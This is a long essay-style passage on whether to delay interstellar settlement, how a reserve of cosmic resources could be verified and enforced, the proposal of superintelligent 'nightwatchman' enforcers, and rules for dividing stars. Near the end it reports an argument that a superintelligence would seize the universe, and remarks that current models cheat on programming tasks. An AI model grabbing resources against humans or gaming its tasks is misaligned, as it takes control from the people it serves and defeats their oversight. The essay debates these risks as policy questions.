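Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculated how much a delay would put permanently out of reach. Light that leaves Earth now can eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, the furthest of which are currently 16.5 billion light-years away. That radius shrinks by about one light-year a year, measured at today's scale. Since volume is proportional to the cube of the radius, the fraction lost each year is

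3 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord's rounded figure of one part in 5 billion is therefore about right. Probes slower than light can reach fewer galaxies but lose nearly the same fraction of them each year.

A century's delay would lose about two parts in a hundred million of the reachable galaxies, or 300 to 400 galaxies. If a delay loses a fraction c of the galaxies, people have to make the rest 1/(1 − c) times as valuable to make up for the loss. The table assumes a 50% chance of a good outcome without a delay, and that other outcomes are worth nothing. The loss figures for delays of a million years or longer are from Ord.

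| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost | Chance of a good outcome needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.0000018% | 50.0000009% |
| 10,000 years | 0.00018% | 50.00009% |
| 1 million years | 0.02% | 50.01% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 51% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | 62.5% |
| 10 billion years | 80% | Over 100%, so nothing could repay it |

Faster probes could also make up for a delay. Raising their average speed from 80% to 81% of the speed of light would add almost 4% to the volume they could reach, about as much as waiting 200 million years would remove.

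Ord's fraction doesn't include the starlight wasted in galaxies that remain reachable. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so waiting a century would waste about two parts in a hundred million of its remaining light. That doubles the loss for stars like the Sun but adds much less for small stars, which can burn for trillions of years. The calculation also depends on the expansion of space continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts.

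Disasters during the wait could cause a far greater loss than galaxies receding out of reach. Suppose that in each century before people settle other stars, civilisation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying itself in a way that settlement would have prevented. The expected loss over one century would be about 5,500 times the loss from receding galaxies. The chance of destruction would reach 1% over 10,000 years and 63% over a million years. A very long reflection therefore makes sense only if people achieve existential security first, as Ord proposes.

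### Other ethical views

In the break-even figures, a good life has the same value whenever it happens. If the future is discounted by 1% a year, a century's delay removes 63% of its value, and at 0.1% a year it removes almost 10%. If a century of reflection raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 60%, the delay would be worthwhile at the lower rate but not at the higher one. Discounting also makes distant resources nearly worthless, since nobody could use those in the Andromeda galaxy for at least 2.5 million years. A person who discounts should therefore want to use nearby resources soon, but has little reason to object if the rest stay closed.

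On a person-affecting view, failing to create a happy person harms nobody. The lost galaxies then matter mainly if people alive today could live long enough to benefit from them. Bostrom thinks the chance of that is too large to ignore, since medicine might one day stop ageing. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk that people die of old age during the wait against the risk that rushing kills everyone.

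Deaths during a delay are a stronger reason to hurry medicine than to hurry settlement. About 60 million people die each year, so a pause that slowed medical research could lead to a great many deaths. A reserve that covered only other stars would not slow that research. Humanity now uses 2.5 kilowatts per person, while the sunlight that reaches Earth comes to about 21 megawatts for each of eight billion people. Bostrom points out that today's billionaires do not seem dramatically happier than people with much less, but also that future technology might keep turning extra resources into longer lives and greater mental powers. Even if it does, a thousandth of the Sun's output, shared equally, would give each person more than twice the power that all of humanity uses today.

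If expanding into space would do more harm than good, delaying it would be a benefit. 80,000 Hours takes that possibility seriously, partly because people living under a cruel regime in space might have nowhere to escape to.

Reflection could persuade later generations not to expand. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes at length, thinks this gives people who care most about preventing suffering a much weaker reason to support reflection than it might seem. If careful, compassionate people controlled the future, they would already avoid most of the worst outcomes. Gloor expects most future suffering to come from events that get out of control before such people can decide anything. By that reasoning, a reserve would be worth having if it kept reckless actors from expanding, even if reflection never led to agreement.

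### Would people use the time well?

The break-even figures are too small to settle whether to wait. In the example with even odds, a century of reflection is worthwhile if its chance of correcting a mistaken plan exceeds its chance of spoiling a good one by about one in 55 million. Nobody can estimate either chance that precisely. A critic who thinks a long pause would make people's values slightly worse can reject the pause without disputing the astronomy.

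Robin Hanson is one such critic, though his model of a race to the stars gives one reason to slow down. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that many small choices add up within decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and he thinks that control would amount to a world government.

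Hanson also expects people to get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. By Ord's figures, a 1% chance of a permanent pause would be as bad as a delay of about 50 million years. The people in power when the pause began would gain the most from prolonging it, and they could always say the debate needed more time.

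The wiki entry *Long reflection* on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a problem with the order of Ord's phases. To remove the risk of catastrophe, people might have to create powerful institutions or make other irreversible choices, which are the kinds of decisions the reflection was supposed to come before.

Others doubt that more time would produce much insight. Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, does not think people can solve moral philosophy in a vacuum. He also asks why a society that had managed to philosophise together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

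Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, supports a long delay but thinks "reflection" is the wrong word for what people need. In Dai's view, humans are bad at philosophy, do not realise how bad they are, and care more about status than they admit. More time to think would not fix this by itself. Dai hopes that humanity has somehow made progress on such flaws over a very long time and might continue if nobody gains the power to stop that progress.

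A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested that moral behaviour may have improved because technology made it easier, since a rich person with machines has less use for slaves. If so, a society that stopped developing its technology might also stop improving morally. Another commenter argued that the order in which people learn things affects their conclusions, so slightly different processes of reflection could end in violent disagreement.

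### A narrower pause

Ord replied to several of these points in the same discussion. He called Hanson's target a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. He also would not set up a formal structure for the debate. He thinks philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have produced great moral progress over thousands of years, and he wants that messy process to continue, ideally for thousands of years more and for millions at most.

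Delaying superintelligence would still require a lot of control over research and computing, and it might delay medical advances that people alive now need. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests a much shorter wait. It predicts that AI-assisted reflection could at some point achieve more in a few years than humans could in a thousand, in which case nobody would have to keep society unchanged for centuries.

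People would then have to judge whether the AI's moral arguments were good, and Dai's list of human flaws gives reasons to doubt they could. MacAskill said in 2018 that it would be reckless to tell AI systems to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred that they supply arguments and perhaps new moral experiences while people made the judgements, at least at first. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* worried that long chains of reasoning go wrong unless people test them against experience, and recommended reflecting while expanding into space.

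A reserve could allow some of that. People could use only the Sun's energy, holding back all but one of roughly 10²¹ stars, and still have room to try many kinds of society. Most of the changes that Hanson thinks only a world government could prevent would remain legal. Hanson accepts that a temporary slowdown in a few areas might be workable if it gave people more time before especially important decisions. A ban on settlement probes for several decades would fit that description much better than a million years of philosophical reflection.

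But an actor that took over the solar system during such a ban could decide who took part in the reflection and ignore any conclusion it disliked. Waiting to settle the stars would then preserve very little choice for everyone else.

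## Monitoring and enforcing a reserve

A reserve would hold only if other states noticed a violation early and were still strong enough to stop it. Near Earth, they could adapt methods that arms inspectors already use or are developing, but nobody has a comparable method for other stars.

### What other states could see

Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it provides no way to check satellites for them. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, gives two reasons. In the 1960s nobody knew how to inspect a satellite in orbit, and inspections on the ground would have exposed secret reconnaissance satellites.

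Tracking has improved greatly since then, and catalogues now list 44,964 objects in orbit, including 16,946 payloads. But tracking does not show what a satellite carries, as experts at a Geneva meeting pointed out in GCSP's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026).

| Activity | What outsiders can observe | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket launch | The exhaust plume and the trajectory | The contents of the payload |
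| Craft in Earth orbit | Position and manoeuvres | Its purpose, and anything very small that it releases |
| Asteroid mine | Traffic and rising heat output | A small mine in its first years |
| Solar collectors | Infrared light, and starlight they block | What the owner uses the power for |

Huber designs a fleet of satellites that would search 7,852 Starlink satellites for a hidden warhead. Each inspector would fire high-energy photons at its target, which would make any nuclear material give off neutrons. With 69 inspectors, the search would take five years and have a 90% chance of finding a single warhead. Seventeen inspectors could check a random tenth of the satellites, with a 37% chance of catching a state that had hidden five warheads. The satellites' owner would have to cooperate, because the inspectors need to come close. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons*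 (2025) proposes a small neutron detector that would rely on natural radiation instead of a beam.

A reserve would be harder to check because a self-copying machine need not contain anything radioactive, and a violator might need only one. If inspectors checked a random tenth of all craft and recognised such a machine 90% of the time, they would find a single hidden one only 9% of the time.

But the machine would do no harm until it had grown. Azcárate Ortega, Cesari and Revill (2023), in *Constant Vigilance?*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, explain that inspectors need only catch significant breaches before they threaten the other parties' security. A 30-gram replicator would need 25 doublings to become 1,000 tonnes of machinery, which would take almost fifteen years if it doubled every seven months, but only about two years if it doubled monthly.

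Inspectors could eventually detect a large project by its heat, because collectors release nearly all the energy they catch as infrared light. But asteroids do the same. In the middle of the asteroid belt, a mine that caught a gigawatt of sunlight would give off about as much heat as a dark asteroid 2.7 kilometres across, and the belt has more than a million asteroids over one kilometre across. Inspectors would need a good catalogue of natural objects to notice when one got brighter. If the energy the mine caught doubled every seven months, after six years it would give off as much heat as an asteroid about 95 kilometres across, and only a few hundred asteroids are that big.

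### Licences and inspections

Payloads are easiest to check on the ground. Governments already have to authorise their companies' launches, and Azcárate Ortega and colleagues list thorough licensing among the signs that a state is keeping its promises. Under a reserve, a licence could require the operator to declare any machine that can copy itself, limit the number of copies and admit foreign inspectors before the payload is sealed.

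Governments would still want to keep their reconnaissance satellites secret. Negotiators could exempt craft that stay in Earth orbit, where others can track them, and require inspections only for those going further. But an exempt satellite could release a replicator too small for most tracking systems to follow.

Checks at launch sites would miss anything that machines build in space. The Outer Space Treaty lets states visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but that right does not cover factories or solar collectors orbiting the Sun. A reserve agreement would have to extend it to them. Inspectors would also need access to the factories' software, because a factory that can make ten permitted collectors can also make ten thousand.

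Few participants at the Geneva meeting thought governments would agree to a formal inspection protocol now. Most support went to pooling tracking data from governments and companies. Some warned that rivals would dismiss an American-led system as rigged, so neutral countries would need the data or the technology to reach their own conclusions.

Many participants thought verification would be most useful as a deterrent, especially if states announced the consequences of a violation in advance. To enforce a reserve, states might first suspend the violator's launches, then cut off its supply of chips and finally disable its machines. Disabling machines would require weapons that a first mover could also use. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* warns that a few states able to intercept launches could deny everyone else access to space. If one country commanded the enforcement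 force, that country could therefore gain the monopoly the force was meant to prevent.

### Two states that do not trust each other

If the United States and China agreed to a reserve, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain most by cheating while the other obeyed, but both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. If they faced the choice only once, each would do better by cheating, whatever the other did, but if they faced it every year, each could punish the other's cheating by ending its own restraint.

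Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 a year while both obey the reserve, and 1 a year if they race. A state that cheats gets 5 in the year before its rival notices, the rival gets nothing that year, and both race from then on. If δ is the value of a payoff next year relative to the same payoff this year, obeying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Obeying is better whenever δ is above one half.

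In his Forethought essay, MacAskill gives several reasons to expect cooperation. Leaders who are already powerful have little reason to gamble on a new world order, and an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their position. Spies and hackers would probably discover cheating, so he thinks the two countries would face the dilemma repeatedly. New factories and power stations are also easier to see than new software. One country could begin by promising to limit the generating capacity it built each year and keeping that promise, and the other could then do the same.

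Few countries would have to take part at first. According to participants quoted in GCSP's *Space Security Dialogue* (2025), rules agreed by the United States, China and Russia would cover 80% of space activity. Participants also said that transparency was difficult in the current political climate. In 2024 Russia vetoed a UN Security Council resolution reaffirming the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, and China abstained. If the three powers cannot jointly reaffirm a rule they have already accepted, they will struggle to agree on rules for a reserve, which would be much more demanding.

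MacAskill also worries that progress could become so fast that a state would hope to leap ahead before its rival found out. A state that succeeded might never face punishment, so the game would stop repeating. In the example, let δ be 0.9 and p be the chance that a cheater wins permanently and gets 5 every year. Cheating is then worth 14 + 36p, compared with 30 for obeying, so cheating is the better choice once p exceeds about 44%. Early detection helps mainly by keeping p low.

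Mistakes could also end the agreement. If the chance of a false alarm were 5% each year, and any false alarm ended the reserve, the reserve would have an even chance of collapsing within fourteen years. States would do better to respond to a first suspicion with an inspection or a short suspension than to abandon the reserve.

### Why punishment fails between stars

If settlers ten light-years away broke the rules, news would take ten years to reach us, and a response at 99% of light speed would take another ten. Industry that doubled every seven months could grow more than 20 billion-fold in that time, if it had enough material. For a violation in the Andromeda galaxy, the news and the response would each take at least 2.5 million years.

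Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months. A message to the nearest star takes about seventeen times as long. It is also unclear who would punish violators, because each settlement would rather strengthen its own defences and leave punishment to others. Even if a settlement tried, it might fail if defenders have a large advantage.

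### A nightwatchman on every probe

In August 2026, Forethought proposed that every probe able to start a settlement carry a superintelligent AI as an enforcer. Forethought called this AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that protects people's rights and does little else. The AI Futures Project had briefly suggested the idea in its supplement to *AI 2040*.

The nightwatchman would have these powers:

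- It would remain stronger than anyone else in its star system, which might require it to monitor heavy industry and any new superintelligent AI.
- It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself, and would stop launches that broke rules against wasteful racing.
- It would inspect how people used computers and other resources, and stop prohibited activities.
- It could enforce contracts between distant settlements, and might collect taxes for shared projects.

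Each nightwatchman's code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise, the settlers would govern themselves. A legitimate authority could change the code, for instance after a vote, and send every nightwatchman the change, along with warnings about newly discovered dangers.

These updates would travel no faster than light. Collecting votes from across the Milky Way could take up to 100,000 years, and the expansion of space will eventually leave some settlements too far away for any message to reach. So a distant nightwatchman would follow an old version of the code for most of its existence.

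Forethought would exempt probes that are very slow or cannot copy themselves, but does not know exactly at what point a probe becomes dangerous. It wants the nightwatchman on the first dangerous probe, since settlers might outrun or overpower a nightwatchman sent later. Jordan Stone, in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long term future*, is somewhat more hopeful about catching up with an early mission. A ship at 10% of light speed would take about 44 years to reach Alpha Centauri, so a ship at 80% of light speed could leave 38 years later and still arrive first. Stone would still prefer to wait, because the settlers might resist.

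### The harms it is meant to prevent

Settlers could seize other people's resources or cause suffering on a vast scale using physics we already understand. The worst cases of suffering probably depend on whether digital minds can suffer.

The third danger is much more speculative. Stone's vulnerable universe hypothesis is that a single civilisation might be able to destroy all the others it could reach, by accident or on purpose. His main example is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it is not, an extreme enough event could create a bubble of lower-energy space that expanded at almost the speed of light and destroyed everything it reached.

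Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, asked 105 physicists about vacuum decay, and 20 replied. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that it is possible and, if it is, an 18.8% chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger it. Eleven put the second probability at 0%, often reasoning that the hot early universe or later natural events would already have triggered a decay, while five put it at 90% or more.

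In *Destroying the universe*, Damon Binder estimates a probability of about 25% for the whole chain. On the standard theory, the energy needed is less than a kilojoule, but someone would have to bring an enormous number of Higgs particles together in one precisely shaped wave, and no known method comes close to doing that. Most of his 25% comes from possible effects of quantum gravity, and he says he is guessing about those.

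Stone's other examples include time travel and strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter on contact. Self-copying weapons need no exotic physics, but settled systems might be able to defend against them. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* thought that most of the dangers it lists either could be defended against or relied on doubtful physics.

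Stone argues that if even one of these dangers is real, a large enough civilisation will eventually set it off. Suppose 100 million independent systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so per century. The chance that at least one does is about 10% in the first century and over 99.99% after 10,000 years. But more settlements increase the risk only if the danger is physically possible. Binder estimates a 75% chance that no number of reckless civilisations could deliberately trigger vacuum decay.

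### Objections to the nightwatchman

Forethought itself raises the most serious objections. Adopting the proposal would be a lock-in event, since nobody could easily remove an enforcer designed to be stronger than everyone around it. A code that was too broad or too hard to change could stop moral progress. If it were too easy to change, someone might forge an update and command nightwatchmen everywhere. Forethought therefore wants people to settle the final code only after careful reflection.

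Identical nightwatchmen would share any flaw. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, one design used everywhere would have a 1% chance of failing everywhere. With a hundred independent designs, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was flawed, but on average only 1% of settlements would have a flawed nightwatchman. Variety is safer if failures stay local, as most seizures or acts of cruelty might, but a single well-tested design is safer if one failure could destroy everything. The choice therefore depends heavily on speculative physics about whether such a failure is possible.

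The nightwatchman would also have to watch people closely enough to detect secret weapons, unauthorised launches and attempts to disable it. Forethought hopes the nightwatchman could monitor mainly large industrial sites and ignore everything outside its code. Some people would still consider this a permanent loss of freedom or privacy.

No current AI could be trusted to act as the nightwatchman. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all settlements and the whole future, to be far below one. With about 10²¹ stars within reach, the chance of failure at each would have to be far below one in 10²¹. Mathematical proofs might show that software follows a specification, but someone would still have to define what counts as suffering or as a legitimate update. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce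 only the narrow code.

The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once people had settled every reachable system and the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. That distance would keep later disasters from spreading between galaxies, but it would not prevent suffering within them.

### Enforcing a temporary reserve

States could probably enforce a reserve within the solar system for a few decades without a permanent enforcer. They would need to inspect launches, watch for growing industry and stay close enough in strength that none could ignore the others. This would be much harder if industry doubled every month, because a state could become too strong to stop before the others finished investigating.

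A ban on departures would not need nightwatchmen either while it lasted, since there would be no distant settlers to control. States would need to decide whether to send nightwatchmen before they lifted the ban. A reader of Forethought's proposal suggested using the time to experiment by increasing everyone's resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and repeating. It would take about thirteen such steps to get from humanity's present energy use to the Sun's full output, so people could learn a lot before they left. The early steps would be safest, because any of the last few could give a cheater enough power to overwhelm everyone else.

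If states could not keep one another in check, they might build a temporary enforcer. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a superintelligent AI that would keep the peace on Earth, stop rivals from building uncontrolled superintelligence and block premature claims to space. The post compares such claims to an imaginary treaty from 1700 in which England gave up its parts of Canada in exchange for the rest of the galaxy. People today would reject that treaty because the powers of 1700 did not represent them or understand what they were trading.

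The world's major powers could amend or retire this enforcement AI by consensus. However, one power that benefited from it could block its retirement, and a temporary enforcer would become permanent. The AI would also need many of the same guarantees as a nightwatchman on a probe.

A commenter on the post pointed out that if the AI prevented war, the powers' bargaining positions would depend on what happened when talks failed. On Earth, they could keep their existing property, but nobody owns the resources in space. If failed talks left the reserve closed, anyone who preferred it closed could reject every offer. If they opened it to all, the strongest power could wait for talks to fail. So the founders would have to settle part of the ownership dispute before they switched on the AI.

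## Rules for dividing what was reserved

Reserving resources only postpones deciding who gets them. Even keeping the reserve closed forever would settle that question, mainly in favor of people who value wilderness.

No way of dividing the resources is neutral, because any rule has to specify who counts. If the 193 members of the United Nations shared the Milky Way's 100 billion stars equally, Nauru, with about 12,000 people, would receive some 43,000 stars per inhabitant, and India about a third of a star. An equal division among the roughly eight billion people now alive would give each person about 12 stars, but nothing to anyone born later, or to digital minds, even if they turn out to be conscious. A utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible might reject both rules and give the stars to whoever would create the most such lives.

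### Six rules compared

| Rule | Who gains | What it rewards beforehand | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First possession | Whoever can launch and build first | Racing and secrecy | Hardly at all once owners can defend their holdings |
| Auction | Rich bidders, and whoever receives the proceeds | Amassing money, colluding with other bidders | Low for permanent titles, higher for leases |
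| Lottery | Winners chosen by chance | Entering many times | Low after the draw |
| Equal shares | Most people, especially the poor | Having more children or copies of oneself | Later rounds can correct earlier ones |
| Existing wealth or power | Rich people and strong states | Accumulating before the cut-off date | Very low, because the winners can resist |
| Allocation by a public body | Whoever controls or persuades it | Lobbying | High if permits expire and the body can enforce them |

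Competing for resources before they are divided can cost as much as dividing them badly. If ten equally matched firms race for a prize worth $100 billion, each has a one-in-ten chance and may spend up to $10 billion, so together they could spend the full $100 billion. Lobbying a public body can waste money in the same way.

The United States used both a race and a lottery to distribute land it had taken from Native American nations. In 1889 it opened part of Oklahoma at noon on a set day, and settlers rushed in to claim plots. Some had sneaked in early and taken good land, which led to years of lawsuits. In 1901 it distributed another part of Oklahoma by lottery, so speed gave no advantage. More than 160,000 people entered for about 13,000 plots.

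If winners can sell, a lottery may have little effect on who ends up owning what was reserved. The FCC gave out many mobile-phone licences by lottery in the 1980s. A group of dentists won the Cape Cod licence and sold it to a telephone company for $41 million. Lottery winners like these keep the sale price, but the licences go to much the same companies that would have won an auction. The FCC began auctioning licences in 1994.

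Galaxies auctioned today would sell very cheaply. One online estimate puts the price of a galaxy between $250 and $25,000. The upper figure assumes buyers would spend all the world's assets, about $500 trillion, on 20 billion galaxies. The lower figure assumes they would spend 1% of those assets. The range stops there because, at much lower prices, whoever held power a thousand years later would probably call the sale unfair and cancel it. Auctioning leases instead of ownership would let later generations sell again at a better price.

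Expiring permits would help a public body only while it stayed stronger than the permit holders. Forethought leaves open what combination of democracy, markets and wise AI advisers should decide how people use space resources.

### First possession and Locke's proviso

First possession has a long philosophical tradition. In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that the world belongs to people in common, but that someone can make part of it their own by mixing their labour with it. His examples include turf cut by a person's servant and ore the person digs, so he might well have included rock dug by the person's machines. But he said the taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, as someone drinking from a large river does. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

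A settler could take one of the galaxy's 100 billion stars and easily meet this condition, but a first mover could not take them all. The Sun is a harder case, because people who lost access to its energy could not quickly replace it from another star. A first mover could take one eight-billionth of its output and leave as much for each other person, but anyone who took more would leave somebody with less. Read strictly, the proviso allows first possession only up to an equal share, which is smaller if future people count.

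Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), preferred a weaker condition, that taking something must not leave others worse off than if it had stayed open for everyone to use. Nobody uses other stars today, so a first mover could claim nearly all of them and say no one had lost anything. Latecomers could reply that they would have gone there themselves. Nozick did not think anyone could take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever they liked, and a monopoly on the Sun's output would be similar.

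Nozick also doubted that labour could show how much a person had acquired. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A self-copying probe that lands on one asteroid raises the same problem.

American policy is closer to rewarding the leader than to meeting either philosopher's condition. Dinner's report on the November 2026 proclamation quotes the line "The nation that leads in space will shape the future of humanity," though it also says that Trump called space a frontier for all humanity.

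### What people would get

In *If the stars were given out today*, the blogger Lovre calculates how many stars people would receive if the Milky Way were divided in proportion to wealth. The world's wealth was about $450 trillion in 2022, so a person would get one star for about every $4,500 they owned. Elon Musk, who had $432 billion at the end of 2024, would get nearly 100 million.

| Net worth | Share of population | Average number of stars each |
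|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 39.5% | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 42.7% | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 16.3% | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 1.5% | 400 |

A person with about $56,000, the world average, would do equally well under this rule and under equal shares. The two poorer groups, which include more than four-fifths of the population, would on average do worse. If the whole reachable universe were divided, using Lovre's figure of 2 × 10²¹ stars, even people in the poorest group would average about three billion stars each.

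The date of the count would also matter. Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) reports that SpaceX's stock-market listing in June 2026 made Musk the first trillionaire. At Lovre's price, a trillion dollars would buy 222 million stars. By mid-October, Torres's *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026) was calling him a "former trillionaire". Anyone who knew the date in advance would have reason to push up the value of their shares just before it.

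Dividing the stars by national power would be unequal too. The United States has about a quarter of the world's output but about 4% of its people, so shares based on output would give Americans about six times as much as equal shares would. Giving the stars to governments instead of individuals, even in proportion to their populations, might also give an autocrat permanent control of a fixed fraction of the galaxy and everyone who ever lived there.

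### The scheme in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project combines several of these rules in the epilogue and space supplement to *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team left this material out of the main scenario because they worried that describing auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

People everywhere would receive claims on space resources and could trade them, including for assets on Earth. The supplement suggests a waiting period before anyone can sell, though it acknowledges that this is somewhat paternalistic. The epilogue also describes a plan to give 10% of the resources to people who had behaved altruistically. Some people would buy up others' galaxies, turning wealth from before AGI into permanent holdings in space. The epilogue treats the resulting inequality as tolerable, since even the poorest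 would be rich by 2026 standards.

Settlers everywhere would have to respect universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. According to the supplement, superintelligent AI might have to work out exactly what those bans cover. A reader asked why people would not also have the AI solve the rest of moral philosophy before dividing anything. One of the scenario's authors replied that this was basically the right approach, but the team had wanted to describe a more concrete outcome.

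The critic who proposed assigning the reserve in shells of 1,000 light-years would be grateful for a future like *AI 2040*'s, but objected in July 2026 to making its inequality permanent. The critic argues that extra years of life may not lose their value the way extra mansions do for a rich person. If usable energy limits how long a mind can run, the owner of a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one.

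That limit is a long way off for a mind like ours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so the Sun's output over its lifetime would power it for around 10³⁵ years, if the owner could store the energy. The critic's argument matters more if people want much larger minds or want to create many other happy minds.

The critic also worries that, before the division, anyone who expected to keep forever whatever they held when AGI arrived would have reason to take reckless bets and fight safety measures that delayed the payout. The supplement warns that people might spend the intelligence explosion competing for advantage if they expected bargaining power to decide their shares. The critic doubts that the reward for altruism would help much, because people could fake good behaviour and most would find it safer to accumulate wealth.

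### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic would instead make shares inalienable, so holders could not sell them, use them as collateral or lease them for a thousand years. The law already contains such limits. Most countries ban the sale of human organs, and Americans cannot sign over their future Social Security benefits.

The critic compares tradable claims to Russia's privatisation in the 1990s. In 1992 the government began giving citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. But later deals also did much to concentrate ownership, especially the 1995 auctions, in which well-connected banks acquired large oil and metal companies at low prices. Russians were also selling during an economic collapse. In *AI 2040*, everyone receives a dividend that reaches $1.6 million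 a year by 2035, so few people would have to sell their claims to pay for food.

Buyers might also struggle to acquire most of the claims. All the world's wealth in 2022 would have paid only about $56,000 for each person's share, so a commenter on the scenario doubted that Earth would have enough money to buy out more than a small minority. But buyers would be far richer by 2040, and the wealth of AI company owners might have grown more than everyone else's.

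One objection to inalienable shares is that they would block trades that benefit both sides. The critic replies that people are also barred from selling themselves into slavery, even willingly, and that nearly everyone would find some use for their stars, even if only to mine them and send the output home. A less strict rule could allow short leases, or let people swap distant stars for nearby ones, while still preventing anyone from giving up their whole share. Regulators would have to watch for leases that renew indefinitely.

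Copying is a problem for any rule that gives each person a share. If newcomers got a share of every later round, a digital person could gain shares by making copies, and copies that doubled monthly would outnumber present-day humanity in 33 months. The critic suggests counting all copies of someone as one person. Someone would then have to judge when a copy had changed enough to count separately, and the rule would not cover children whom parents had designed to share their own aims. A fixed list of people alive on a certain date would be simpler, but it would exclude everyone born later.

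### Gains from trade

A ban on sales could prevent very valuable trades if people want very different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss this in "Convergence and Compromise", an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*. Some people want a little of everything, so each extra galaxy soon adds almost nothing for them. Others want as much as possible of one thing, such as happy lives, and value the billionth galaxy as much as the first. Trade between these groups could leave both much better off.

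For example, suppose one group wants variety, another wants happy lives, and each starts with half of the stars. The first group gives the second group four-fifths of its stars. In return, the second group promises to allow no torture anywhere and to leave one star in a thousand untouched. The second group can now use about 90% of all stars instead of 50%. The first group keeps 10%, which is still more than it has uses for, and gains protections that apply everywhere.

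People who care where their stars are could also trade with people who do not. Suppose two groups each held half of every galaxy, and one cared only about the Milky Way. It could trade its half of all the other galaxies for the other group's half of the Milky Way. The first group would then have twice as much of what it valued, and the second would have almost twice as much in total.

Two groups that each want as much as possible of different things have less to trade, but they might still find a use of resources that both like. If each group thought this compromise was 80% as good as its own ideal, using all the stars for it would give each group 80% of the most value it could get from them, compared with 50% if they split the stars equally and each pursued its own ideal.

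Such trades could lead to a good future even if few people set out to create one. If only 1% of people wanted to use their stars for the good of others, they would get 1% of the stars under equal shares, but might buy many more from people who had little use for theirs. The July critic's proposed ban on sales would prevent this. But sales could do just as much harm if the keenest buyers wanted something terrible, or if buyers' wealth depended mostly on having owned the right stocks in 2026.

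Trade also needs several owners, since someone who already has everything has little to gain from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about threats. A group that knew what others hated most, such as suffering, could threaten to create it unless the others met its demands. Even if most threats worked without anyone carrying them out, they would reward people for being dangerous.

Promises are hard to check over long distances. Forethought imagines a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl agrees to run hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy agrees to run copies of Earl. From far away, computers running hedonium would probably look like computers running copies of Earl. Even if Earl could tell them apart, he might keep his side of the deal for two million years before learning that Andy had cheated. Traders would do better to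 settle such deals before anyone left the solar system, or to send a trusted enforcer with the settlers.

### Whether property would survive

Most of these rules assume that people and AI systems will still respect ownership after AI has surpassed humans. Simon Lermen rejects this in *On Owning Galaxies*, a post from January 2026. He was responding to people who expect their OpenAI shares to buy moons and galaxies, which he blames on "a huge lack of imagination". He asks readers to imagine being a superintelligent AI that could keep the universe or give it to less intelligent beings who might later replace it. He thinks the AI would keep the universe.

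Zvi Mowshowitz raises two other doubts in *Dos Capital*. He argues that if AI systems can own capital, the best investors among them will end up with all of it. Even if they cannot, he sees no reason to expect others to respect private property on the scale of galaxies forever. He notes that the essay he is answering already proposes limiting property rights through heavy taxes on wealth.

One reply to Lermen accepts that nobody will own anything if AI systems turn against people, but describes a middle case in which the systems follow their developers' published rules and obey the law. Governments and companies would then ask these systems how to get through the transition safely. Many of the people asking would be rich, and nobody would have time to design a new economic order, so money and ownership might continue. Others answered that today's models still cheat on programming tasks, so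 they may not have absorbed the rules they are supposed to follow. They added that new elites have often pushed aside old ones during technological upheavals. A small committee controlling the AI might see no reason to honour anyone's shares.

AI might also overturn property rights out of concern for fairness. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander considers superintelligent systems that remove inequalities, perhaps after letting the rich enjoy their status for a generation or two. He is not optimistic, because a company would first have to tell its AI to use its own moral judgement.

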